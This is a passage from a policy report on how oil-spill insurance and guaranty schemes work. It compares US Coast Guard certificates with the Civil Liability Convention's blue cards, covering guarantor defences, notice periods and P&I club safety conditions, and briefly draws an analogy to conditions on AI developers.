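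The Coast Guard does not appear to publish how many certificates it revokes after a guarantor withdraws, how many it reinstates, or how many ships it detains or turns away for lack of cover. There seems to be no well-documented case of the Coast Guard stopping a ship after its guarantor withdrew. The closest example involves a different certificate, which cruise operators need to show they can refund passengers if a cruise does not take place. In April 2019, the Federal Maritime Commission told the operator of French America Line that it intended to revoke this certificate. It later did so, which barred the company from offering, advertising or running cruises, according to the commission's *French America Line Prohibited from Offering, Advertising, or Conducting Passenger Cruises*. The case shows that a US agency will shut down a ship operator over a financial certificate, but it is unclear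 whether a guarantor's withdrawal played any part.

The lack of cases has at least two plausible explanations. Owners may take the threat so seriously that they almost always replace the guarantor or leave in time, so the rule works without enforcement. Or the Coast Guard may seldom act against ships whose cover has lapsed. Figures on how many ships were in US waters when their guaranties ended, and what happened to them, would help settle the question.

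## Why a guarantor cannot hold its conditions against spill victims

A guarantor's cancellation notice protects it only from spills that happen after the guaranty ends. If a ship spills oil while the guaranty is in force, the victims can claim from the guarantor without suing the owner first, a right called direct action. The guarantor must pay them even if the owner neglected the ship, hid its faults or stopped paying the premium.

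### What a guarantor may still argue

The Oil Pollution Act, as published by FindLaw, allows a guarantor only three kinds of defence: the owner's own defences, the owner's wilful misconduct, and defences the Coast Guard authorises by regulation. CERCLA also bars policy defences in claims over hazardous substances, according to the U.S. Code.

The Coast Guard listed the defences available to a guarantor in its detailed rule, the Federal Register's *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994). Insurers feared owing more than they had promised, so the agency added three defences that limit the amount or kind of claim.

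| What the guarantor may argue | Example |
|---|---|
| The owner has a defence under the Oil Pollution Act or CERCLA | An act of war caused the spill |
| The owner's wilful misconduct caused the spill | The owner had the ship sunk for the insurance money |
| The claims exceed the guarantied amount | Victims claim $200 million from a guarantor that promised $150 million for oil |
| The ship's official tonnage certificate supports a lower amount | The certificate of a 3,100-ton double-hull tanker wrongly gives 2,990 tons, so the guarantor owes at most $7.5 million instead of $21.5 million |
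| The claim arises under some other law | A fisherman sues under a state pollution statute |

The tonnage defence fails if the guarantor knew, or should have known, that the certificate was wrong. Of the five defences, only wilful misconduct lets the guarantor rely on how badly the owner ran the ship.

Under the current statute, in PolicyRisk's *§2716 Financial responsibility*, the U.S. Coast Guard may specify which contract terms, conditions and defences a guaranty must or must not contain, as long as this serves the purposes of the Act. It could therefore try to require a safety condition in every guaranty, although a condition that left victims unpaid would be hard to reconcile with those purposes. Instead, its current form for shipbuilders, repairers and sellers provides that the cover does not depend "in any way upon any contract, agreement, or understanding" between the insurer and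 the operator.

A ship's guarantor must answer a claim even when the owner can pay. The statute restricts such claims only against guarantors of offshore facilities, such as drilling platforms. A claimant can sue these guarantors directly only if the responsible party has failed to pay because it is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy, or if the claimant is the US government. Before Congress added this restriction in October 1996, they faced direct claims on the same terms as ships' guarantors.

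Claimants do sue guarantors directly. On 7 November 2007, the container ship *Cosco Busan* hit a bridge support in San Francisco Bay and spilled 58,000 gallons of oil. Just over three weeks later, the Justice Department sued the pilot, the ship's owner and manager, and its guarantor, SIGCo, according to Claims Journal (2007). According to Law360's *Kirby Inland Marine, LP v. Shipowners Insurance and Guaranty Company Ltd*, a private barge company also sued SIGCo in 2015 over a spill in Galveston Bay, and SIGCo replied that the ship it had guaranteed was not the source of the oil. SIGCo could make that argument because it concerned whether the shipowner was liable at all.

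A guarantor can face a large claim even if no oil reaches the water, because the Act also covers the cost of dealing with a substantial threat of a spill. SIGCo disputed a $40 million government claim of this kind for four years before settling, according to Insurance Day's *SIGCo slams US government ‘coercion’ over $40m OPA90 claim*. The government is often the claimant because the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay for clean-up and compensate victims first. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2715. Subrogation*, the fund then takes over the victims' rights, and the Attorney General can sue the guarantor to get the money back.

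### A tanker out of class

A ship is in class while a classification society certifies that it meets the society's standards of construction and upkeep. P&I clubs normally make this a condition of cover. Suppose the owner of the 60,000-ton tanker lets the ship's class lapse, a corroded tank gives way, and the spilled oil causes $40 million of damage. The owner's company is worth $20 million.

The owner asks its club to pay, and the club refuses because the owner broke the condition. If the victims had no other source of money, they could collect at most half of their losses. But the guarantor promised up to $150 million for oil, and the expired class certificate is no defence, so it owes the victims the full $40 million. It might argue wilful misconduct if the owner knew about the corrosion and sailed anyway. It would then have to prove that this misconduct caused the spill, and the expired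 certificate alone does not prove that.

The guaranty protects victims only up to its amount, so an insurer's conditions can still hurt victims of a very large spill. Suppose instead that the spill does $200 million of damage, and that the owner loses its right to limit liability because illegal activity caused the spill. The guarantor pays $150 million. If the ship were well kept, the club would normally pay the other $50 million, since P&I cover for oil pollution usually goes well above the guaranty. Because this ship was not, the club can refuse, and the owner has only $20 million. The federal fund or the victims must bear the last $30 million.

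### The clubs refuse

The International Group clubs announced early in the rulemaking that they would not give guaranties under the new Act. They were the obvious candidates, since they already insured most of the ships and had given the Coast Guard guaranties under earlier US law.

The clubs' main reason was fear of unlimited liability, not the loss of their policy defences. The Coast Guard pointed out that they had long accepted direct action without those defences under the 1969 international convention. But an American owner can lose its limit fairly easily, and state laws may impose no limit at all. The clubs and their main reinsurer, Lloyd's of London, argued that American courts would find a way to make the guarantor pay without limit too. The Coast Guard replied that nothing in the Act supported this, because Congress had capped what a guarantor owes.

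The refusal was also a form of pressure. The Coast Guard believed that the industry was resisting its rule because it opposed the Act itself. Gard's *US pollution* (1996) partly supports this view. The club told its members that it would help other firms issue guaranties as long as this did not jeopardise the long-term effort to remove the threat of unlimited liability in the United States.

The threat was serious because the clubs had a virtual monopoly on cheap pollution insurance. Their supporters argued that neither oil nor other goods would move in US trade if the clubs stayed out and nobody replaced them. The Coast Guard kept its rule, concluding that commercial insurers and bonding companies would provide the missing coverage and that more operators would insure themselves or rely on a parent company. One broker had told it that at least 32 bonding companies were interested, with a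 combined capacity of more than $1 billion. The Coast Guard also refused to let owners count their club membership as an asset when self-insuring, because this would not give victims prompt and certain payment.

It did, however, stagger the deadlines. Self-propelled tankers needed new evidence of financial responsibility by 28 December 1994, and tank barges by 1 July 1995. Other ships had until their old certificates expired, or until 28 December 1997 at the latest. The new guarantors therefore did not have to cover all of the roughly 23,000 ships at once.

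Tanker owners still only narrowly obtained guaranties. West of England's *OPA 90* (1994), which the P&I club sent to members in the month of the deadline, described four schemes and said the terms had been changing so fast that the club was faxing regular updates. One of the four, OPAClub, planned to back its guaranties with a bond and wanted a letter of credit from each owner, worth at least $3.5 million for a tanker fleet. OPAClub never issued the guaranties, and a competitor took over the reinsurance designed for it. By early 1995 only two schemes were generally available, according to the UK P&I Club's *Circular 2/95* (1995): First Line, which used a Bermuda company called Stockton Re as guarantor, and Shoreline, a new mutual insurer also based in Bermuda.

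The trade disruption never happened, as an article on Shoreline's website notes. The Coast Guard was right that guarantors would appear, but much too optimistic about bonding companies, since operators rarely if ever used surety bonds.

### Guaranties built around club cover

The clubs went on covering their members for oil pollution, so in an ordinary spill the new guarantors could expect the owner and its club to pay. Their main concern was cases like the out-of-class tanker, in which the guarantor owed the victims and the club owed nothing. Difference-in-conditions cover fills this gap by paying when the owner's breach of a condition stops the main policy from paying.

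The three main schemes divided the loss differently.

| Scheme | Highest guaranty | What the owner had to repay when the club would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| First Line, 1995 | $300 million, or more on request | Everything the guarantor had paid |
| Shoreline, 1995 | $395 million | Nothing, unless the owner had also broken Shoreline's rules |
| SIGCo, from December 1996 | $400 million | None of the claims and only costs above $50,000, unless the owner had also broken SIGCo's conditions |

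First Line was only a guaranty. If it paid $40 million for the out-of-class tanker, the owner immediately owed it that amount, and First Line's own reinsurance did not protect the owner.

Shoreline reinsured its risk with Centre Re, a Bermuda reinsurer, for up to $395 million per certificate, with an initial ceiling of $600 million overall. Centre Re then bought a policy in London against losses that arose when a club relied on a defence in its rules. The policy covered most of the common defences, and Centre Re bore the first $10 million of such losses each year. For the out-of-class tanker, the London underwriters would probably have borne much of the cost of the breach, although they had no part in setting the club's condition. They excluded one risk, the loss of club cover through the owner's insolvency or winding up, when an owner is least able to repay anyone.

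SIGCo replaced First Line in December 1996. The managers of three clubs, Gard, Steamship Mutual and the UK Club, had helped Stockton Re develop SIGCo, although their clubs still refused to be guarantors. SIGCo began with $25 million of capital. For each ship and incident, it kept the first $1 million of loss and reinsured the next $399 million, according to the UK P&I Club's *US Oil Pollution* (1996). A trust for its shipowner clients held its ordinary shares. The UK P&I Club's *Oil pollution risks in the US* mentions that another club, Skuld, assisted a smaller guarantor called Arvak.

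With only $1 million of its own at stake, SIGCo had little direct reason to care whether a ship would cause a $10 million loss or a $150 million one. It now keeps more of the risk. Under SIGCo's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024), its reinsurance supports guaranties of up to $700 million per ship, and it retains the first $1 million of a loss plus 40 percent of the part between $20 million and $80 million. If it paid $150 million for the tanker and recovered nothing from the owner or club, its share would be:

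$1 million + (40% × $60 million) = $25 million.

A sister company in the Isle of Man would bear $8 million of this, leaving SIGCo with $17 million. SIGCo had about $89 million of equity at the end of 2023, so the loss would be significant but SIGCo would survive it. The reinsurers matter more to the victims, because SIGCo could not pay many claims of this size alone. The Coast Guard's rule gives victims no right to claim from a guarantor's reinsurers, so if a guarantor failed, victims would have to wait with its other creditors. SIGCo reports that the Coast Guard must approve its reinsurers, which reduces this risk.

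Large losses have been rare. *Merger set to reduce COFR costs* (Mulrenan, 2014) reports that Shoreline had no claims in its first twenty years. Shoreline merged with Arvak to form Maritime Insurance Solutions, which still sells guaranties under the Shoreline name. SIGCo paid about $1.1 million in claims in 2023 and recovered all of it from reinsurers. But it held another $15.6 million in reserve for unpaid claims, after adding $4.5 million that year for incidents in earlier years.

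Competition also made the terms easier for owners. In 1997, SIGCo stopped charging them for legal costs above $50,000, as the UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/98* (1998) records. By then, owners of dry cargo ships could get a bond of up to $70 million for $1,000 a ship, but they had to promise to repay the bonding companies in full.

### What connects the club to the guarantor

A ship's P&I club usually sets its operating conditions, but a separate guarantor, usually SIGCo or Shoreline, gives the notice that ends the certificate. If a club expels a dangerous ship, that alone does not affect the ship's right to enter US waters. The guarantor must first learn of the expulsion and decide to give notice.

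Letters from the club partly link the guarantor to the owner's cover. In 1994, West of England agreed to confirm that a ship was entered with it and that the guaranty did not count as a second insurance of the same risk. It also agreed to treat a payment by the guarantor as if its member had made it. A club traditionally reimburses an owner for what the owner has paid, so without the letter it might argue that its member had paid nothing. Some guarantors also required the club to notify them if it cancelled the cover, in terms similar to the notice it gave to banks with a mortgage on the ship.

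The clubs kept these letters as limited as they could. West of England's lawyers worried that an American court might treat even a letter as a promise to pay victims. The club's board approved the letters after the Coast Guard confirmed in writing that Stockton Re would be the sole guarantor and that its approval did not depend on any evidence from a club. The UK Club went further and advised members not to name its usual American correspondent as their agent for receiving legal papers. It could not provide the differently worded letters that Arvak requested.

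A guarantor's terms can also put the owner's club cover at risk. Cofrsure, another Bermuda scheme, could pay a claim over the owner's objection and treat the payment as conclusive proof that Cofrsure had been liable. The owner then had to reimburse it in full. The UK Club warned that a member might be unable to recover this money from the club, presumably because the club would pay only for a liability the owner actually had.

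Guarantors also want owners to keep their club cover. First Line required evidence that an owner had renewed its club entry on 20 February 1995, the renewal date for club policies. The UK Club told members to send this evidence early to avoid endangering their right to the guaranty. SIGCo now accepts only owners with $500 million of P&I cover.

Shoreline's *Summary of Changes Appearing in the MISL COFR Master Agreement (2019)* lists the main changes Shoreline made to its contract that year. The owner's statements and warranties now apply throughout the agreement instead of only at the start. Shoreline can end the agreement if the owner still has not paid an overdue premium 48 hours after Shoreline issues a notice, so a tanker with a spotless record could still lose its guarantor. The agreement ends automatically if the Coast Guard stops accepting the guaranty. Shoreline can also amend the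 terms on its own, effective the day it issues the amendment.

Losing club entry is probably at least a ground for ending either firm's current contract with the owner, given how much the guarantor relies on the club, but it is unclear whether the loss ends the contract automatically. It cannot end the guaranty itself, which lasts until thirty days after the guarantor gives notice. If the club withdraws on 1 March 2027 with immediate effect, and the guarantor's notice reaches the operator and the Coast Guard on 8 March, the guaranty ends on 7 April. The guarantor then backs a ship with no club cover for 37 days, which gives it a strong reason to send the notice quickly.

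The Standard Club proposed in 2013 that clubs issue the guaranties themselves, and estimated that this would save about $40 million a year. The plan would also have let the firm that sets the conditions end the certificate directly. Mulrenan reports deep-rooted opposition from the managers of rival clubs. The chairman of Shoreline's managers argued that the extra cost was small for the protection the clubs received, since most of the money went to reinsurance.

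### How conditions still reach the owner

A guarantor can hold an owner to its conditions through the price of cover, the threat to give notice of cancellation, and the owner's duty to reimburse it. Evidence from shipping suggests that these three differ considerably in strength.

The price of the guaranty is too low to give owners much reason to maintain their ships better. SIGCo's clients paid $27.6 million in premiums in 2023. Mulrenan put its fleet at 11,000 ships in 2014, and if that number has not changed much, the average is about $2,500 a ship, or just under $2,000 after the credits SIGCo gives long-standing clients. A large tanker probably pays several times that, since SIGCo charges tankers mainly by the voyage. But even a free guaranty would not persuade an owner to spend $1 million on maintenance. The credits depend on how long an owner has been a client and how much it has paid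 in premiums, not on its safety record. The price is low partly because the club carries most of the risk, so a careful owner's reward would have to come through the club's own premium.

The duty to reimburse is potentially much larger. Under First Line's terms, the out-of-class tanker's owner would have owed $40 million, but a company worth $20 million cannot pay that, so Shavell's judgment-proof problem returns. Under SIGCo's 1996 terms, the owner would owe nothing for the claims if it had kept SIGCo's own conditions, even though it had broken the club's. If SIGCo's conditions also required the ship to be in class, the owner would owe the money. The contract's terms therefore decide whether the breach costs the owner anything. An adherence condition for an AI developer would raise the same issue, although the largest developers could afford to repay far more than a company with one ship.

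The owner also depends on its club to cover oil liabilities above the guarantied amount and the many other claims a casualty can produce, such as those for crew deaths and injuries. Without that cover, the $200 million spill would bankrupt the owner. The need for this cover alone gives a solvent owner good reason to comply with the club's conditions, but an owner with few assets has much less reason to do so.

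That leaves the threat of giving notice of cancellation. An owner worth $20 million and one worth $20 billion both lose access to US waters if their guarantor leaves and they cannot replace it. The threat also works before a spill, but only if someone discovers the broken condition in time. If nobody learns that a class certificate has lapsed until after a spill, notice will come too late to prevent the damage, and the guarantor will still have to pay for it.

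## Blue cards and State certificates under the international conventions

Outside the United States, the P&I club that insures a tanker usually also guarantees payment to spill victims. It sends a government a blue card, a statement that the ship has the insurance a convention requires, and the government then issues a State certificate to the ship. A club that ends the cover partway through the year must notify that government, and it remains liable to victims for another three months. No separate guarantor such as SIGCo has to learn that the club has ended its cover and decide whether to end its guarantee too. A ship that breaks a club's condition can therefore lose its certificate more directly than in the United States, though usually more slowly.

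### From the club to the port

Governments have relied on blue cards since the first Civil Liability Convention took effect in 1975, according to West P&I's *Compulsory Insurance* (2011). When a club insures a Greek tanker, for example, it addresses the card to the Greek authorities, who issue a certificate listing the ship, owner, insurer and expiry date. The ship carries the certificate, and the Greek registry keeps a copy. If the tanker calls at Rotterdam, the 1992 convention (text published by the IOPC Funds) requires Dutch officials to accept the certificate as if their own government had issued it.

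A blue card names only the registered owner, whereas a US certificate names the ship's operator. The convention makes the registered owner liable and bars most claims against charterers, managers and operators. Some governments wanted the card to name the charterer running the ship as well. The UK P&I Club's *Blue Cards* (2010) lists eight of them, including France, Liberia and Singapore. A few clubs appear to have agreed to add the charterer before the International Group decided to stop the practice.

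A certificate cannot remain valid longer than the insurance it certifies, and club cover normally runs for a year from noon on 20 February. Most ships therefore need a new certificate every year, while a US certificate can last three years. The Group's guidelines for its underwriters, attached to Steamship Mutual's *The Entry into Force of the Nairobi International Convention* (2014), let a club issue next year's blue card early if the owner has agreed to renew or promises in writing to insure with one of the Group's clubs. An owner who breaks that promise must reimburse the club for anything it pays under the card. A club that doubts the promise can refuse to rely on it.

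Each government decides which insurers it accepts. Singapore's Maritime and Port Authority (MPA, 2026) accepts tanker blue cards from the twelve International Group clubs and eight other insurers. Britain approves an insurer before issuing any certificate that relies on it, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Certificate of proof of civil, passenger, other liability insurance*. But if Dutch officials doubt that the insurer on a Greek certificate could pay, the convention entitles them only to ask Greece for a consultation. One lenient government can therefore let ships with a weak insurer into every member's ports. The US Coast Guard avoids this problem by approving every guarantor itself.

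### Ships from countries outside the convention

A ship gets its certificate from its flag state if that state has joined the convention. If it has not, any member state may certify the ship. Britain is one of several that do this, and it charges £31 for each certificate.

The United States is outside the Civil Liability Convention, so an American tanker that trades with Europe needs a certificate from another government. In 2019, the American vessel *OSG 209* held a British certificate. A Greek tanker bound for Texas needs a US certificate even if it has a valid Greek one. If the tanker's club cancels its cover, the owner has to deal with two guarantors, two authorities and two notice periods.

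The two schemes are similar because Congress borrowed from the convention. In the Federal Register in 1994, the Coast Guard described the American financial responsibility rules as essentially those of the 1969 convention, without its limits on liability. Joining the convention would have meant overriding the states' oil spill laws.

### What Article VII requires

Article VII of the 1992 convention sets the insurance rules, including the 2,000-ton threshold for persistent oil. The clubs treat oil as non-persistent if at least half of it by volume distils at 340°C and at least 95 percent at 370°C, so a tanker carrying only petrol needs no certificate under this convention. Port states apply the threshold to what the ship actually has on board, so an empty tanker can arrive without cover but needs it to leave with 50,000 tons of crude. The owner of a tanker carrying 1,900 tons does not have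 to insure but is still strictly liable for a spill.

The insurance must equal the owner's limit of liability. For the 60,000-ton tanker this is:

4,510,000 + (55,000 × 631) = SDR 39.2 million, or about $52 million.

The same ship's American guaranty for oil would be $150 million.

Insurance does not satisfy the convention if it can end less than three months after the insurer notifies the authorities that keep the ship's registry or, for a ship from a non-member country, the authorities that issued the certificate. The same rule applies to any change that would make the cover inadequate. If the Greek authorities receive notice on 1 March 2027, the club remains liable for spills until 1 June. An American guarantor that gave notice on the same day would remain liable only until 31 March.

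Cover can end before the three months' notice is up if the owner surrenders the certificate or the government issues a new one. Under the convention, an owner who finds another club in two weeks can therefore release the old club early. But in the standard blue card, the club promises three months' notice with no mention of either exception, so it is unclear whether the old club could rely on them.

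The other, more important exception is that cover may expire on the date in the certificate without any notice to the government. A club that is unhappy with a ship in January can decline to renew its cover and let the card lapse on 20 February. If the club tells the owner on 1 February, the owner has nineteen days to find new cover, less than the thirty days' notice an American guarantor must give. The three-month rule therefore protects owners and victims only from cancellation during the year.

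Victims can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer can use the owner's own defences, except bankruptcy or winding up, and can also plead the owner's wilful misconduct. An American guarantor has much the same defences. The convention specifies misconduct "of the owner himself", so misconduct by the crew alone is presumably not enough. The insurer can require the owner to join the case, but has no other defence based on its contract with the owner.

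If the Greek tanker went out of class and caused $40 million of damage, as in the American example, its club would have to pay the victims itself. It would presumably then try to recover the money from the owner, who may not have it. According to Gard's *Risks covered*, the certificate makes a club directly liable even if the owner concealed something when applying for cover. A club must also pay for pollution caused by terrorism, which its ordinary rules exclude.

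The club therefore has more reason to check its own conditions than it does in the United States, where a separate guarantor must pay claims the club can refuse. The other clubs share the part of the claim above $10 million, which weakens but does not remove this incentive.

A flag state must not let a ship trade without a certificate. A port state must ensure that insurance is in force for any ship above the threshold, whatever its flag, that enters or leaves a port in its territory or an offshore terminal in its territorial sea. The convention lets each country decide how to enforce this and does not require detention or fines. The flag state also sets the conditions on which a certificate stays valid, so national law determines whether a certificate becomes void as soon as the notice runs out.

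### Why the clubs accept direct action here

The clubs said they refused to be American guarantors because they feared unlimited liability. Several provisions of the convention protect them from it. The insurer can limit its liability even if the owner loses that right through its own recklessness. Victims can claim from the owner only under the convention, so they cannot add a larger claim under local law. A club can therefore work out before it issues a card that the 60,000-ton tanker could cost it about $52 million in direct claims. The Coast Guard called the limits in the 1969 convention "practically unbreachable".

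American law also caps what a guarantor owes. Daniel Sheehan, who ran the Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center, told a 1996 hearing that Congress had built a "fortified castle" around guarantors and that the Coast Guard had added a moat (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility*, 1997). Chris Horrocks of the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, supported the clubs at the same hearing, arguing that potentially unlimited liability would threaten the survival of the worldwide P&I system. Because the clubs share large claims, an unlimited American judgment could fall partly on owners who never send a ship to the United States.

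The Coast Guard had the better argument on the wording of the two laws, so the clubs' objection makes sense mainly as distrust of American courts. Direct action cannot have been the clubs' decisive objection, since they accepted it under the convention. Some of the owners' representatives did blame it, however, and Horrocks wanted Congress to remove it.

Winthrop Wyman, whose company transferred oil from large tankers to smaller ones in the Gulf of Mexico, testified that the clubs had offered to wire the Coast Guard at once if an owner fell behind on premiums or left its club. The Coast Guard could then have stopped the ship before it reached US waters. This would have linked club cover to the right to trade without making the clubs liable to victims, but the Act required a guarantor who would pay them. Witnesses estimated that the separate guaranties were costing $60 million to $70 million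 a year. Under the convention, one insurer provides both the cover and the guarantee, so owners do not need to pay a second firm.

### Four later conventions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has used the same model for other kinds of damage.

| Convention | Ships that need a certificate | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| Bunkers Convention 2001, on pollution from a ship's own fuel | More than 1,000 gross tons | Yes, since 2008 |
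| Nairobi Convention 2007, on removing wrecks | 300 gross tons or more | Yes, since April 2015 |
| Athens Convention 2002, on passengers | Licensed to carry more than 12 passengers | Yes, since April 2014 |
| HNS Convention 2010, on hazardous and noxious cargo | Any size, if carrying such cargo | No, starts on 29 November 2027 |

The Bunkers and Nairobi blue cards have the same three-month notice clause as the oil cargo card. Most tankers also need the Bunkers certificate because they carry fuel as well as cargo. Under the Bunkers Convention, victims can also hold a bareboat charterer liable, but only the registered owner has to insure.

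The Nairobi Convention normally applies in a country's exclusive economic zone but not in its territorial sea, the first 12 nautical miles from the coast. If a ship sinks 5 miles offshore, the coastal state may therefore be unable to claim directly from the insurer unless it has extended the convention to those waters. According to Steamship Mutual, only three of the first eleven members had made that extension by October 2014.

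Passenger ships need separate cover for war and non-war risks. The clubs provide the blue card for non-war risks, while firms such as Shoreline sell the one for war risks. Losing either cover invalidates the certificate, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Cancelled liability certificates* (2016), so either insurer can stop the ship from operating by withdrawing its cover.

The HNS Convention will add a great deal of paperwork. Thirteen states had joined by 30 June 2026, according to the HNS Convention (2026) website. *IMO LEG 114* (2026), from the shipowners' association BIMCO, reports an estimate that 65,000 ships will need certificates and concern about whether governments can issue them in time. *Biuletyn IMO nr 06 2026 LEG 113* (2026), from the Polish classification society Polski Rejestr Statków, warns that ships will need new certificates in February 2028 because the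 clubs renew their cards in February. That is only about twelve weeks after the convention takes effect.

Britain has already had trouble with smaller surges in applications. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency reported delays when the Nairobi Convention took effect in 2015. In 2017 it warned that foreign ships applying after 1 February would probably not get certificates by 20 February, and suggested that they apply to another country. A backlog can therefore leave a well-insured ship without a certificate.

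### Where the chain is slow

Suppose the Greek tanker's club ends its cover on 1 March 2027 because a classification society has withdrawn the ship's class. Under the Group's guidelines, the club should email the Greek authorities that day, and not before. A club that delays may lose its right to share a later claim with the other clubs, which could cost it up to $30 million more on a $40 million spill. The owner has no cover of its own from 1 March, but the club's promise to pay victims continues until 1 June.

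In its standard notice, the club asks the government to recover the State certificate. This is difficult if the certificate is on a ship at sea and the owner does not want to return it. The tanker's certificate shows an expiry date of 20 February 2028, so if the Greek authorities fail to recover it, it will still look valid for almost nine months after the club's liability has ended. The convention does not require the club or the flag state to warn other countries, so officials in Rotterdam may not know about the cancellation.

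The British government used to publish a *List of withdrawn certificates still in circulation*. The last edition, from October 2019, has 73 entries covering 45 ships. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency added a certificate only after the insurer had cancelled the insurance and the notice period had run out. Twelve of the ships had certificates due to expire on 20 February 2020, so an officer who looked only at the document could have accepted it for nearly four months after the list came out.

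These ships may well have had other insurance. Five of the twelve were CMA CGM ships that had used the same club, so their owner may have moved them to another insurer or flag. The list does not include reasons for the cancellations. It is good evidence that Britain struggled to recover cancelled certificates, but it does not show how many ships used them to trade without cover. The agency has since withdrawn the list and no longer maintains it.

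### Electronic certificates and checks

The clubs' own cards went electronic first. By 2011 most governments accepted them as PDF files, and each club had a website where officials could check whether it insured a ship. The IMO's Legal Committee had endorsed the change in November 2010. A few countries did not accept electronic cards, and in 2014 Russia and some Vietnamese offices still wanted paper.

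Britain now emails State certificates to applicants. When an insurer gives notice, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency cancels the electronic certificate and no longer has to recover a paper one. But a saved PDF looks the same after cancellation, so a foreign port officer still has to check a current record. A club's website is only a partial check, because during the three-month notice period it may show that the ship has left the club even though the club is still liable to victims.

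In 2026 the IMO's Legal Committee discussed how governments should verify insurance, according to Polski Rejestr Statków. The Nautical Institute's *Legal Issues at the IMO* reports that the IMO's new guidelines on registering ships include an insurance check. This check should help catch uninsured ships when they join a register, but cover can end at any time afterwards. BIMCO adds that the committee encouraged governments to coordinate the issuing of HNS certificates. There does not yet appear to be a shared register where a port officer can see whether any member's certificate is still valid. Such a register would also make forged certificates easier to detect.

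### The two schemes compared

| | United States | 1992 Civil Liability Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the certificate | The Coast Guard, for ships of every flag | The flag state, or any member if the flag state has not joined |
| Length of notice | 30 days | Three months, or none if the cover simply expires |
| Who receives the notice | The Coast Guard and the ship's operator | The authority that keeps the ship's registry, or the one that issued the certificate if the flag state has not joined |
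| What the insurer can argue against victims | The owner's defences, the owner's wilful misconduct, and limits on the amount and kind of claim | The owner's defences except insolvency, the owner's wilful misconduct, and the liability limit |
| What stops the ship | A ban on using US waters, refusal of clearance, and possible detention or seizure | The flag state's duty to stop it trading, and port checks enforced under national law |

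## What insurers require of shipowners and why they withdraw cover

P&I clubs make safety a condition of cover, but an owner that breaks a condition does not usually lose its insurance straight away. The club can refuse to pay the owner's claims while the ship stays entered with the club and keeps its certificates. Cover ends only if the club decides to end it. Clubs also withdraw cover for reasons unrelated to how an owner runs a ship, such as unpaid premiums, sanctions and wars.

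### Safety conditions

Clubs that share their large claims need broadly similar terms, so the London P&I Club's *Class 5 The Protecting and Indemnity (P&I) Rules & Clauses 2026/2027* (2026) are probably typical. They require an owner to:

- keep the ship fully classed with a society the club has approved, and give 30 days' notice before changing society
- tell the society promptly about any damage that might need repair
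- carry out the society's requirements and recommendations by its deadlines
- let the club see the ship's class records
- submit the ship and its safety management to inspection if the club asks, and correct any deficiencies by the club's deadline
- meet the flag state's rules on construction, equipment, crew, safety management and security, and keep the ship's statutory certificates valid.

The club presumably wants warning of a change of classification society because an owner might switch to a more lenient one to avoid an expensive repair.

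Classification societies and flag states do most of the inspecting. To enforce most of these conditions, the London club only has to check whether a certificate is current or a repair is overdue. It applies its own standard when it sends an inspector, who can examine the company ashore as well as the ship. The Shipowners' Club's *2026 Club Rules* (2026) have a similar rule on vessel surveys and management audits, which that club amended this year. The London club accepts no responsibility for what its inspectors miss, so an owner cannot contest a refused claim on the grounds that the club's inspector found nothing wrong.

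Two broader rules cover carelessness that is not on the list. The club's Members' Committee can reduce or reject a claim if the owner took less care than a reasonable *uninsured* owner would have taken. This directly addresses Shavell's worry that a fully insured owner has no reason to be careful. The club can also issue safety recommendations during the year, such as for a particular cargo or route. An owner who ignores one and has an accident must prove that following it would not have helped.

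### What a breach costs the owner

The club pays nothing for liabilities that arise while an owner is in breach of any condition on the list, unless the Members' Committee makes an exception. The breach need not have caused the loss. Suppose the 60,000-ton tanker goes out of class on 1 March 2027, and a sailor falls down a ladder on 10 March. Under the wording of the rule, the club can refuse to reimburse the owner for the hospital bill, even though a valid class certificate would not have prevented the fall.

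However, the breach does not end the insurance contract. The State certificate remains valid, the club remains liable to spill victims under its blue card, and an American guarantor may not know about the breach. Owners must report material changes in the risk, but an owner who has let the ship's class lapse may not want to report it, so the club may not find out in time to cancel.

If the club's own inspector finds deficiencies, the club can end the cover immediately and refund the premium for the rest of the year. Alternatively, it can keep insuring the ship but exclude accidents that the deficiencies cause. It can also postpone this exclusion to a fixed date, and drop it if the ship passes another inspection by then. An owner with corroded tanks might, for example, have until 1 April to repair them.

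An exclusion puts pressure on the owner without stopping the ship, but it does not bind spill victims. If a corroded tank fails, the club still has to pay the victims under its blue card and then try to recover the money from the owner, so it has a stronger reason to cancel if the owner has few assets.

The club can end any owner's cover on seven days' notice, without having to prove a breach or give a reason. It can therefore cancel because it suspects a ship is unsafe or finds the owner unprofitable. An owner can normally leave only on 20 February, after giving 30 days' notice.

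### Other grounds for ending cover

The London club's rules treat the various grounds quite differently.

| Ground | Effect on the owner's claims | Effect on the insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a safety condition | The club pays nothing for liabilities that arise during the breach | Continues unless the club gives notice |
| Deficiencies found by the club's inspector | The club can also exclude accidents that the deficiencies cause | The club can end it immediately |
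| Failure to report a material change in the risk | The club can exclude losses that the change caused | The club can end it, with effect from the start of the policy year |
| Late payment | The owner loses all its claims, including those from earlier accidents | Ends on the next 20 February, or earlier if the club gives notice |
| Sale or total loss of the ship | Claims from earlier accidents survive | Ends automatically |
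| Winding up of the owner or its parent company | Claims from earlier accidents survive | Ends automatically |
| Change in the ship's management | None | The club can end it |
| Sanctions | The owner bears what reinsurers or other clubs cannot lawfully pay | The club can change its rules during the year or give notice |

Late payment has harsher consequences than a safety breach. An owner who lets the ship's class lapse in March can still recover for an accident in February, but one who fails to pay a premium in March loses the February claim too, even if it had paid everything due when the accident happened. If an owner makes clear that it does not intend to pay, the club can end the cover immediately by written notice.

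Under the US certificate scheme and the international conventions, the notice period does not depend on why the insurer is cancelling. American rules for underground fuel tanks, whose owners (mostly petrol stations) must also show that they can pay for leaks, set different periods for different reasons. Insurers must normally give 60 days' notice, for example when leaving the market, but only 10 days' notice if the owner has not paid the premium or has misrepresented something (US Environmental Protection Agency, 2011).

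### How often clubs cancel for safety reasons

Clubs do not appear to publish how many ships they drop, or why. The nearest figure is the 4,000 notices a year that the Coast Guard expects from American guarantors, which is not broken down by reason.

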